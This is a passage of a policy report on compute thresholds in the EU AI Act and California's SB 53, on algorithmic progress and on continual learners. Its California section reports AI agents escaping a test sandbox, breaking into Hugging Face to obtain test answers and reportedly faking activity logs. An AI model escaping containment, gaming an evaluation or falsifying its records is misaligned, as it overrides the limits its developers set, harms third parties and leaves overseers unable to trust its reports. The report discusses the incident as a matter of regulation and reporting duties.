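| GPT-6 Astra, standard | September 2026 | about $26,000 | semi-private set | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning | September 2026 | about $19,000 | semi-private set | 99.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, standard | December 2026 | not stated | semi-private set | 81.2 |

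GPT-6 Astra plays this well without changing its parameters. It writes down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and plans with them, so what it learns stays in its notes and stored reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and summarise long histories.

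On this test, the systems that learn a new game from the least experience are among those that took the most computation to train. That is some evidence against the small-compute scenario, or at least against the idea that only a new kind of learner could match people's sample efficiency. But the evidence is limited because the games are simple worlds where nothing happens until the player acts and almost everything is visible. A file of notes may not be enough for learning a profession over several years.

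The competition entries cost far less to run, since they had to run offline on a single GPU. At $2 an hour, nine hours costs $18, about a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's bill. But that doesn't include training the underlying models. ARC Prize (2026) describes the leading entries in June as agents built around language models that anyone can download. The Duck used Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion parameters. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. If it trained this one on about as many, the training took around 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula, some 60 times what eight H100s can do in a year.

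Small teams have shown that they can quickly get better results from a model that somebody else paid to train. In a single trial, Banwait, an independent researcher, found that a language model used 200 to 300 actions and failed when it received a game's first level as raw numbers. The same model finished the level in six actions when it had a picture, a description of the shapes and the ability to write code.

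### Keen Technologies and Ineffable Intelligence

John Carmack has kept Keen Technologies small on purpose. He announced $20 million of funding in 2022, and told the podcaster Lex Fridman that year that the code for general AI would probably run to tens of thousands of lines, few enough for one person to write. In May 2025 he demonstrated a robot that plays a real Atari console using a camera pointed at the screen, motors on the joystick, and one computer that learns on a consumer graphics card. EfficientZero and BBF learned from simulated games that pause while the program computes, so BBF can take several hours to learn from two hours of play. A real console doesn't pause, so a program making 15 decisions a second has 67 milliseconds for each, including any learning it does. Carmack also wants one program to learn a series of games without forgetting the earlier ones. Keen has not announced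 a general learner.

David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, roughly 50 times what Keen announced. If the company spent all of it on chips at $2 per chip-hour, it could do about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, well over both legal thresholds. Silver's past work suggests why he might want so much compute. AlphaZero (2017), which his team built at DeepMind, learned chess without human games, but it played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate them.

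Carmack's robot has to learn from a single stream of experience in real time, so his method must use both data and computation sparingly. Silver can generate as much simulated experience as his chips allow, so his version of learning from experience may still need a data centre.

### What it has cost to develop better methods

Whether a small team could find a much more efficient method depends partly on how much computation the research takes. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, that went into Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the chips the researchers used. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP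 because they only rearranged a calculation without changing its result, although testing some of those nine required many chips.

He then asked how many of these innovations would still have been possible under each of two legal limits. The first capped total operations at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which was roughly 10^21 FLOP, or what one H100 can do in about a month. The second capped hardware at eight H100s. Each limit would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

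The transformer, one of the most important ideas in modern AI, would have fallen under both limits. Google's researchers trained all the models for their 2017 paper on one machine with eight chips, and Barnett estimates the total compute at 4 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 could do that in a little over a day, which a graduate student could afford.

But the measure misses most failed experiments, because papers rarely mention them. Barnett also counts only the paper that introduced each idea, not the earlier research it built on or the later work that showed it held up at larger sizes. His totals are therefore lower bounds on the compute researchers used. They may still be higher than what researchers needed, since people with fewer chips would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

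The total compute used to develop an innovation has also been rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount. If that continued until 2028, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A small team could not afford research on that scale. However, these innovations were improvements to enormous language models, which researchers naturally test on large models, so the trend may not apply to someone looking for a method that works on a few chips.

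### Improvements that need scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to be more pessimistic about small teams. They retrained small language models with one modern improvement removed at a time, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so the total saving over a pre-2017 network was 8-fold, not the 22-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after they added other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

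Gundlach and colleagues think scale explains most of the difference. Before transformers, the standard language model was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Both improve with more compute, but the transformer improves faster, so the gap widens. In the experiments, it grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as the target became harder. They extrapolate it to 352-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. The total reaches 3,360-fold when they add the smaller improvements and a better balance between model size and data, which also matters more at scale.

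The extrapolation is long, because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. Training it on the usual 20 tokens per parameter would take only about 10^17 FLOP. They acknowledge that a small change in the slope of the LSTM's curve would greatly change the multiplier, and that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, large developers have gained much more from new algorithms than small ones have. But "small" here means something like 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 does in 25 seconds. The 2023 figure at the large end of their range equals one H100 running for a year. A team with eight H100s for a year is therefore at the top of this range, and could benefit from nearly all the gains they describe. Their result is a much bigger problem for hobbyists and students than for the team in the small-compute scenario.

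The harder problem for small teams is recognising a good idea. An improvement whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of these improvements might even make a small model worse. Researchers who could only run small experiments would discard such improvements.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The same disagreement about scale explains why estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ so much. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a formula to hundreds of published models. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 2.1-fold a year for developers whose budgets grow with the industry's.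 Their upper limit of 100-fold at small scale over the same 11 years is equivalent to at most about 1.5-fold a year.

If the compute needed falls 2.8-fold a year, a task that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^23 in less than seven years. The same drop would take about nine years at 2.1-fold and about 17 at 1.5-fold. The calculation covers only what today's methods can already do, so it does not predict when anyone will build a general continual learner.

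Ho and colleagues considered whether new algorithms change the slope of the scaling curve, but left this out of their main model because the effect looked negligible in their data. Gundlach and colleagues reply that newer algorithms and bigger budgets arrived together. A gain that depends on scale would then look like one that comes with time. The controlled experiments in the newer study can separate the two, but they cannot reach the scale that matters most, so neither method settles the question alone.

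Measured efficiency growth also depends on the starting point chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues take a series of ever larger transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency appears to grow 63 percent a year when they are compared with an LSTM, but the same models remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout the series.

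Estimates also differ in what they include. Both of these studies concern pretraining. Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, gives an example of gains from later training: OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason at length before answering. It scored 77 percent on a hard science test where GPT-4o, probably the model it was based on, scored 48 percent. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. One estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues equates the move to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although such models cost more to run. Better data is another large but uncertain source of gains. An estimate that left out reasoning and data would miss much of what has changed since 2023.

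### Who would find the method first

None of these rates covers the discovery of a completely new kind of learner, which would be a jump from the trend. Still, there are good reasons to expect a large laboratory to make that discovery.

A large company's simplest advantage is the number of attempts it can make. Suppose a full-length trial of a continual learner takes 10^23 FLOP, the lower of the mid-range brain estimates. A company that set aside 10^26 FLOP, as much as one training run at California's threshold, could run a thousand trials, while a team with eight H100s could run one a year.

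Large laboratories also have AI systems to help with the search, including models they have not released. Steven Byrnes, who doubts that such systems would help much, gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an idea that can stay hidden for a long time. Faisal reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge has since produced a proof with Anthropic's model Claude, so the example no longer supports Byrnes's doubts. Unlike a proof, a learning algorithm has to be run before anyone can tell that it works, so AI researchers are more useful to a company that can also run their experiments.

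On the other hand, large companies have strong reasons to keep improving the products they already sell. A new kind of learner would probably start out worse than a language model at nearly everything, and its supporters within the company would have to compete with profitable projects for chips. Silver and Sutton are both pursuing their approaches at start-ups. Many outsiders are also looking. In 2026, 8,466 teams entered the two ARC competitions. Most were adapting existing models, but Vakde and others are specifically trying to improve sample efficiency, using hardware that individuals can buy.

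By assumption, the finished method works on about 10^23 FLOP, so a discoverer wouldn't need a larger training run to see its advantage, unless early versions are much less efficient than later ones. The number of trials the search would take is uncertain. A small team has a real chance if a crude version already beats the alternatives after a few days on a few chips, as the transformer did. But if the method needs several parts that are useless separately, a laboratory that can run a thousand trials has a large advantage. The second case seems somewhat more likely, given how many capable people have tried small experiments on continual learning without finding the method.

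A government could try to delay the discovery by limiting research compute. Barnett's count suggests that this would achieve little, while Gundlach and colleagues think it could slow algorithmic progress substantially. They disagree less than it seems, because Barnett gives every innovation equal weight and asks whether its original experiments would have fitted under a cap, whereas Gundlach and colleagues look at how much compute each one saved and at what scale. A cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed the first transformer paper but blocked DeepMind's later experiments on balancing model size and data, which involved training more than 400 models. If a method works at small scale, only an extremely low cap would prevent individual trials, though a looser one could still reduce how many a large laboratory ran.

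Such a limit would do much less once the method was published or leaked, since copying it would take only one successful run. Methods for building language models already spread freely. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed only five and took the other 12 from other people's work.

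## The European Union's 10^25 threshold and a model that never stops training

If the central brain-based estimate of 10^24 FLOP is right, a team copying a published method for a general learner could stay well below the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The Act still gives regulators ways to reach such a model, and a learner that keeps training after release might eventually cross the threshold anyway. How well either route would work depends on details that legislators wrote with language models in mind.

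### Two tiers of duties

The European Commission enforces this part of the Act and explains how it interprets it in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, called a provider, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

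A model belongs in this upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and the Commission won't accept safety measures as a reason for exemption.

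The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria it should consider, which Heim and Koessler say include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and its number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law, to account for developments such as better algorithms.

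According to the guidelines, a model enters the upper tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. But unless the Commission adds other criteria, only compute triggers the duty to notify. If a small team's model trained with 10^24 FLOP matched the best models in the world, the team would owe the other upper-tier duties but would not have to tell the Commission that the model existed.

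The comparison with "the most advanced models" could also let a dangerous system through. The Commission expects the required level to rise as AI improves. By the time a small team builds a learner that can do most human work, large companies may have much stronger models, and the learner would then fall short of that level. The Commission could still try to designate it for having an equivalent impact, but the main test compares a model with its rivals, which is a poor guide to how much harm the model could do.

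### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a start-up with little revenue, the limit is €15 million, about a hundred times the computing cost of a 10^23 FLOP training run.

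The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The scientific panel held its second regular meeting that month.

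Finding an unknown developer is a different job. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including the compute figures.

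Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discuss how regulators might verify training runs, including undeclared ones. They suggest comparing different measurements of the same run, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. If a model were trained on eight chips in an office, only whistleblowers would be much help, and a team of five people would include few potential whistleblowers.

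### Would an agent without language qualify?

These duties apply only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission decided that it could not list those tasks precisely, so its guidelines give an indicative test instead. A model probably qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters. The Commission gives language special weight because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

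An agent that learned by acting could fail both parts of the test. Eight H100s running for a year would only just reach the compute limit, so a slightly smaller project would fall below it. The agent might also control a robot or play games without producing any language. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess or video games, which is out of scope because it generates no language, images or video. The Commission adds that the model's narrow range of tasks confirms this.

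But the guidelines make an exception for any model that fails the indicative test and still turns out to be general, so an agent that doesn't use language but could do many unrelated jobs should qualify. A system able to do most intellectual work would probably use language anyway.

The rules are harder to apply to an agent that becomes general after its release. Suppose David Silver's company sold an agent that had learned without human text and could not yet speak. If the agent then learned to speak from its customers, the rules might start to apply to it six months after its release, even though nobody had decided to train a language model. The provider would have to notice the change and apply the test again.

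According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission originally proposed a limit of 10^22 FLOP. In a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission explains that its examples of models below 10^23 came from academic groups and non-profits doing research, and that it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. That is sensible for today's small language models, but if general AI could be learned on little compute, such a group might build the first general learner.

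The Act also exempts models used only for research before they are put on the market. A model used internally counts as on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. On a plain reading, a team that kept its learner private and used it only for more AI research would have none of these duties.

### What counts towards 10^25

For the upper threshold, the European Commission asks providers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updates its parameters. If a provider generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments whose results only the researchers used. Its estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent.

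An ordinary language model's total training compute stops growing once its developer freezes the parameters, but a continual learner's would keep growing for as long as anyone used it. The guidelines seem to cover this case. Under them, a model counts as the same model throughout its life, including after its release, and providers of models below the threshold should keep monitoring the total.

However, the Act's explanatory text describes cumulative compute as computation used to improve a model "prior to deployment". A provider could argue that the compute its learner uses to learn from customers after deployment does not count. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

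Providers can also leave the training of separate "value functions", networks that estimate how much reward an agent can expect from its situation, out of their compute count. These networks matter much more to an agent that learns from rewards than to a typical language model, and training them may take up a good part of the agent's computation.

The guidelines also exclude the compute behind the teacher model in distillation, the technique of training one model to imitate another. A company whose learner was approaching 10^25 FLOP could train a new network to imitate it and count only the compute used for the imitation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions distillation as a way to keep comparable capabilities below a threshold.

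Early notification would be difficult too. The Commission expects a developer to estimate its total training compute before the large initial training run, because developers plan such runs and reserve chips in advance. Erben and colleagues propose notification when the developer commits resources to that run. A continual learner's total depends on how many people buy it and how much they use it, so its developer could only estimate the total from expected sales and use.

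### A thousand copies that pool what they learn

A single learner that uses 10^15 FLOP per second would take 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to reach 10^25 FLOP. If 1,000 copies ran continuously and pooled what they learned, they would together reach that total in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months.

| Copies pooling what they learn | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP at 10^14 FLOP per second each | Time at 10^15 FLOP per second each |
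|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,170 years | 317 years |
| 100 | 32 years | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 116 days | 12 days |

These times assume that the learner has used no compute yet. If the original learner had already used 10^24 FLOP, it would reach the threshold in a tenth less time at 10^15 FLOP per second.

A thousand customers is not many for a commercial product, so a successful learner could cross the threshold within months. The customers could pay for the compute instead of the developer. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, or $14,000 for each of 1,000 customers. The upper-tier duties would apply only after the product had spread, even though the original copy was already general before it went on sale, at 10^24 FLOP or less.

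Pooling may be impractical, since nobody knows how to merge what many copies of such a learner have learned. If the copies stay separate, each one adds only 10^22 FLOP in four months. The European Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of that model, which might imply adding the copies' compute together. But the total would be a poor measure of any one copy's capability, because no copy would contain what the others had learned.

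If the copies do pool their learning by merging parameters, the compute used to train all the merged parameters counts toward the total under the guidelines. Whose compute that is depends on where the copies run and who merges them.

If the company runs every copy on its own servers, it is fairly clear that the company should count all the training compute and notify the Commission. Under the guidelines, control of the parameters is an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, and the company has that control.

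Customers might instead run the copies on their own machines and send what the copies learn back to the company. The company would then release a merged model whose abilities came partly from its customers' compute. Under the general rule, the company should count that compute, but it would have to ask customers how long they had run their copies.

It becomes much less clear if customers exchange updates directly with one another. Under the guidelines, people who modify someone else's model become its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If they can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an upper-tier model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. Anyone who passes the limit with an upper-tier model also takes on the upper-tier duties.

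A customer running one copy at 10^15 FLOP per second would need more than ten years to add a third of the original 10^24 FLOP. The time is the same at 10^14 FLOP per second, because the original total is then ten times smaller too. A person can learn a new profession in much less time, so if the learner is as quick as a person, a customer could transform what its copy does without becoming its provider. The rule also rarely applies to language models, because they are usually adapted by fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third.

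Pooling gives the opposite result. After four months, each customer's copy would contain learning from all 1,000 copies, which took 10^25 FLOP, or ten times the original training. If all of that compute counts towards the modification, every customer who offers their copy to others becomes the provider of a model above the threshold. The Commission is unlikely to want hundreds of notifications about nearly identical models. It would probably look for a coordinator to treat as the provider, as the guidelines usually do for joint projects, but an informal network of customers may not have one.

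### Audits and liability when the model keeps changing

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Georgetown University law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that continual learning would undermine much more than the threshold. The paper starts from the observation that regulators tend to treat a model as a finished product. If using a model changes it, there could eventually be at least as many different models as users, and the compute that went into the original would be a less and less reliable guide to any of them. The EU's running total of compute partly addresses this because it can continue after release, but it measures how much a copy has learned, and regulators need to know what it has learned.

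Audits before release have the same weakness. An auditor might correctly find that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. A drug company or university laboratory could then use the model for ordinary research, and the model might gradually learn the missing knowledge without anyone intending it. Users might also weaken the developer's safeguards, deliberately or by accident.

The AI Act's upper-tier duties require providers to keep assessing risks for as long as the model is in use. A provider could do this if the copies run on its own servers, where it can test each copy regularly and limit how the copy changes. This would be much harder if customers run copies at home or in their own offices. Many customers could do so in the small-compute scenario, because a copy running at 10^15 FLOP per second needs only two or three H100s.

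Wilf-Townsend illustrates the problem of liability with the example of an insurance agent who uses an AI model. A developer trains the model not to discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for the insurance industry. The agent uses it for so long that the model starts to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent caused the change, but did not intend it and could hardly have detected it. The developer understands such risks much better, but its own version of the model worked properly. The software company had some control and expertise, but perhaps not enough of either.

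Large AI companies now have both the expertise to find risks and the control to reduce them, which makes them the obvious ones to hold responsible. Continual learning would move some of that control to users who lack the expertise. Wilf-Townsend thinks this would also weaken entity-based regulation, which applies rules to companies rather than to individual models.

He suggests that regulators may want to monitor models continuously, inspect individual copies, or restrict how developers let their models change. He also warns that monitoring each user's copy would raise serious privacy concerns. He admits that all of this is speculative, and continual learning might turn out to be little more than a better memory.

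His examples assume that a capable, well-funded developer built the original model. A team of five might understand its learner well but have no staff to monitor thousands of copies and no money to compensate victims. He worries that some users would be too poor for lawsuits to deter them, and in the small-compute scenario the developer might also be too poor.

Rules about how AI is used would work better. Heim and Koessler point out that the AI Act also regulates particular uses, such as hiring and education, whatever the model's compute. An employer that uses a discriminatory system is easy to find, even if nobody knows who trained the system. These rules offer much less protection against someone who secretly uses a learner to design a weapon.

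### Hooker's case against thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds well before continual learning became a legal topic. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. She also objects that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

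Her evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons slightly overstate the case against compute thresholds, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, and a small model can train on far more text. Still, better data and training methods clearly let developers get more from each FLOP.

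*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a model below a threshold could become as powerful as one above it if it were allowed to compute for longer when it answers. Regulators could try to count that computation too, but the total would then depend on how each person used the model. A continual learner would create the same difficulty, and a further one if each user's changes to it were permanent, as they might be.

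One of Hooker's two main proposals is a threshold that moves automatically to cover a certain percentile of the models released each year. If the ranking used compute, a small-compute learner would be near the bottom, so the threshold would miss it. The other proposal is an index that combines several measures of risk and performance, which could identify the learner, but only if somebody tested it.

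### When the danger is below the filter

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands thresholds, which they defend only as a first filter. Evaluators can then find out what the models above the threshold can do, and regulators can decide which precautions to require. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency fully investigates a polluted site only if a contaminant's concentration is above a set level.

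*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar defence. Until governments can evaluate AI systems well, compute and cost may be the only workable measures. If developers only have to register models that cross the threshold, a mistake burdens them very little and the government learns a lot about advanced AI.

This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a closer look can clear them. It does not help with dangerous models that the filter misses, since nobody examines those. Similarly, screening sites by the concentration of a pollutant works if dangerous sites nearly always have high concentrations. If a new chemical were deadly at a thousandth of the usual level, investigators would never visit the worst sites.

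Heim and Koessler admit that some low-compute models could be dangerous, but say that other rules would deal with part of that risk. Their defence works for today's language models, but it would fail if general AI could be learned on little compute, because the compute threshold would miss the most important system.

To catch a learner that used slightly more than 10^23 FLOP, the Commission would have to cut the threshold a hundredfold, to the level of its indicative test for a general-purpose model. This would nearly merge the two tiers. An annex to the guidelines lists eight existing models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, all tiny by current standards, and six of them took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. The providers of those six would have to notify the Commission and carry out upper-tier risk assessments, or prove that they should be exempt.

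Most of the pressure is to raise the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Heim and Koessler describe a dilemma that better algorithms create. Developers need less compute to reach a given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but more small companies can then reach that ability too, which is a reason to raise it and spare them the regulatory burden.

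The European Commission (2025) published studies on measures other than compute. They cover how to identify high-impact capabilities directly, how to use a model's reach as a criterion, and how to decide from changes in behaviour whether a modified model is a new one. The behavioural approach would suit a continual learner much better than the one-third rule, because an important change might take very little compute. But somebody would have to test each copy repeatedly.

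For now, the Commission would have to rely on its power to designate a model below the threshold. A small-compute learner would look unimportant by most of the criteria in Annex XIII. It would have used little data and compute, might have few parameters, and would have few users at first. Only its capabilities would stand out, and the Commission would need to learn of them from the scientific panel, a complaint or the news.

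If a start-up sold access to the learner openly, that could happen quickly. The Commission could designate the model, demand information, test it and, if necessary, order a recall. But the provider's duties under the designation would begin only when it heard of the decision. By then the team might already have put the learner online for anyone to download, and a recall would not remove the downloaded copies.

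## California's 10^26 threshold and the Hugging Face break-in

California sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European Union's. The European Commission can extend the EU's rules to a model below its threshold, but no California agency has that power under the state's law. A learner trained with 10^24 FLOP would reach 1 percent of California's threshold. The law had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part, and state officials later said it had no duty to report. Some people blame the compute threshold for the lack of a duty, and others blame the law's definition of harm.

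### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

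Anyone who trains or starts training such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is also a "large frontier developer". Revenue alone doesn't bring a company under the law, so a firm could earn billions from a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and have no obligations under SB 53, provided it had never trained a model with more compute.

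All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, which means the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

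Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. When they release a frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

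New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as also relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

California's legislators knew that they were leaving small developers out. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledged that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Newsom signed SB 53 a year after he vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which also focused on the largest and most expensive models. In his 2024 veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned that this focus "could give the public a false sense of security".

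### Why OpenAI did not have to report the break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents being tested escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. They ran on at least two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

Under SB 53, a developer has to report an event only if it involves a frontier model and also counts as a critical safety incident. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

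1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

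Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, rule out the first three because nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. They think the break-in may have involved the fourth, deception, and point out that OpenAI had not designed its test to elicit an attack on a real company. But they doubt that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because its link to any future mass harm is remote. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

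They were writing in July, before the evaluation group METR reported on its investigation in late August. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, though it doesn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only deception, and only in an evaluation meant to produce it. KQED therefore overstates the exclusion in its simpler explanation, that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. If an agent had killed someone during the same test, OpenAI would have had to report the death, assuming the agent ran on a frontier model.

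State officials have been less precise. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, which could have meant the compute threshold or the level of harm. His office later said, in a statement also reported by Mission Local, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which suggests he meant the level of harm.

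Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish is the main source for the claim that relying on the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He made it in a statement on 4 December, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use for training, so it isn't clear how he could know that OpenAI's models were below the threshold. None of the officials and lawyers quoted above gives a figure for either model.

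The definition of harm is therefore the better-supported explanation, and it would have been enough on its own. Even if both models used more than 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI could argue that nothing reportable had happened. If either used less, the law only encouraged OpenAI to report incidents involving that model, however serious they were. Both limits may have applied, but the statute and the known facts can establish only the limit on harm.

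Legislators added both limits in the same round of amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, lists amendments made in response to the bill's opponents. One excluded models below the compute threshold, and another narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. A third removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers.

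The changes OpenAI requested in August also suggest that compute was not the main problem. The company asked California to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to include conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 already covers incidents from internal use, but a model still in training may not have used 10^26 FLOP yet, and a continual learner never finishes training.

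The European Union's rules worked better in this case. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable under those rules, although similar incidents in future may not be.

### McCandlish's disclosure about Claude

According to McCandlish's statement, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and some used much less. These models include some that advanced the state of the art. McCandlish credits better algorithms for many of the recent gains, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

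SB 53 was written for companies like Anthropic, one of the best-funded AI companies, but most of Anthropic's new models are apparently not frontier models under the law. This is a serious problem for SB 53 even if nobody ever builds a continual learner. Anthropic is a frontier developer if it trained just one model above the threshold, but the duties to publish reports and disclose incidents apply to frontier models, so they would not cover its models below the threshold.

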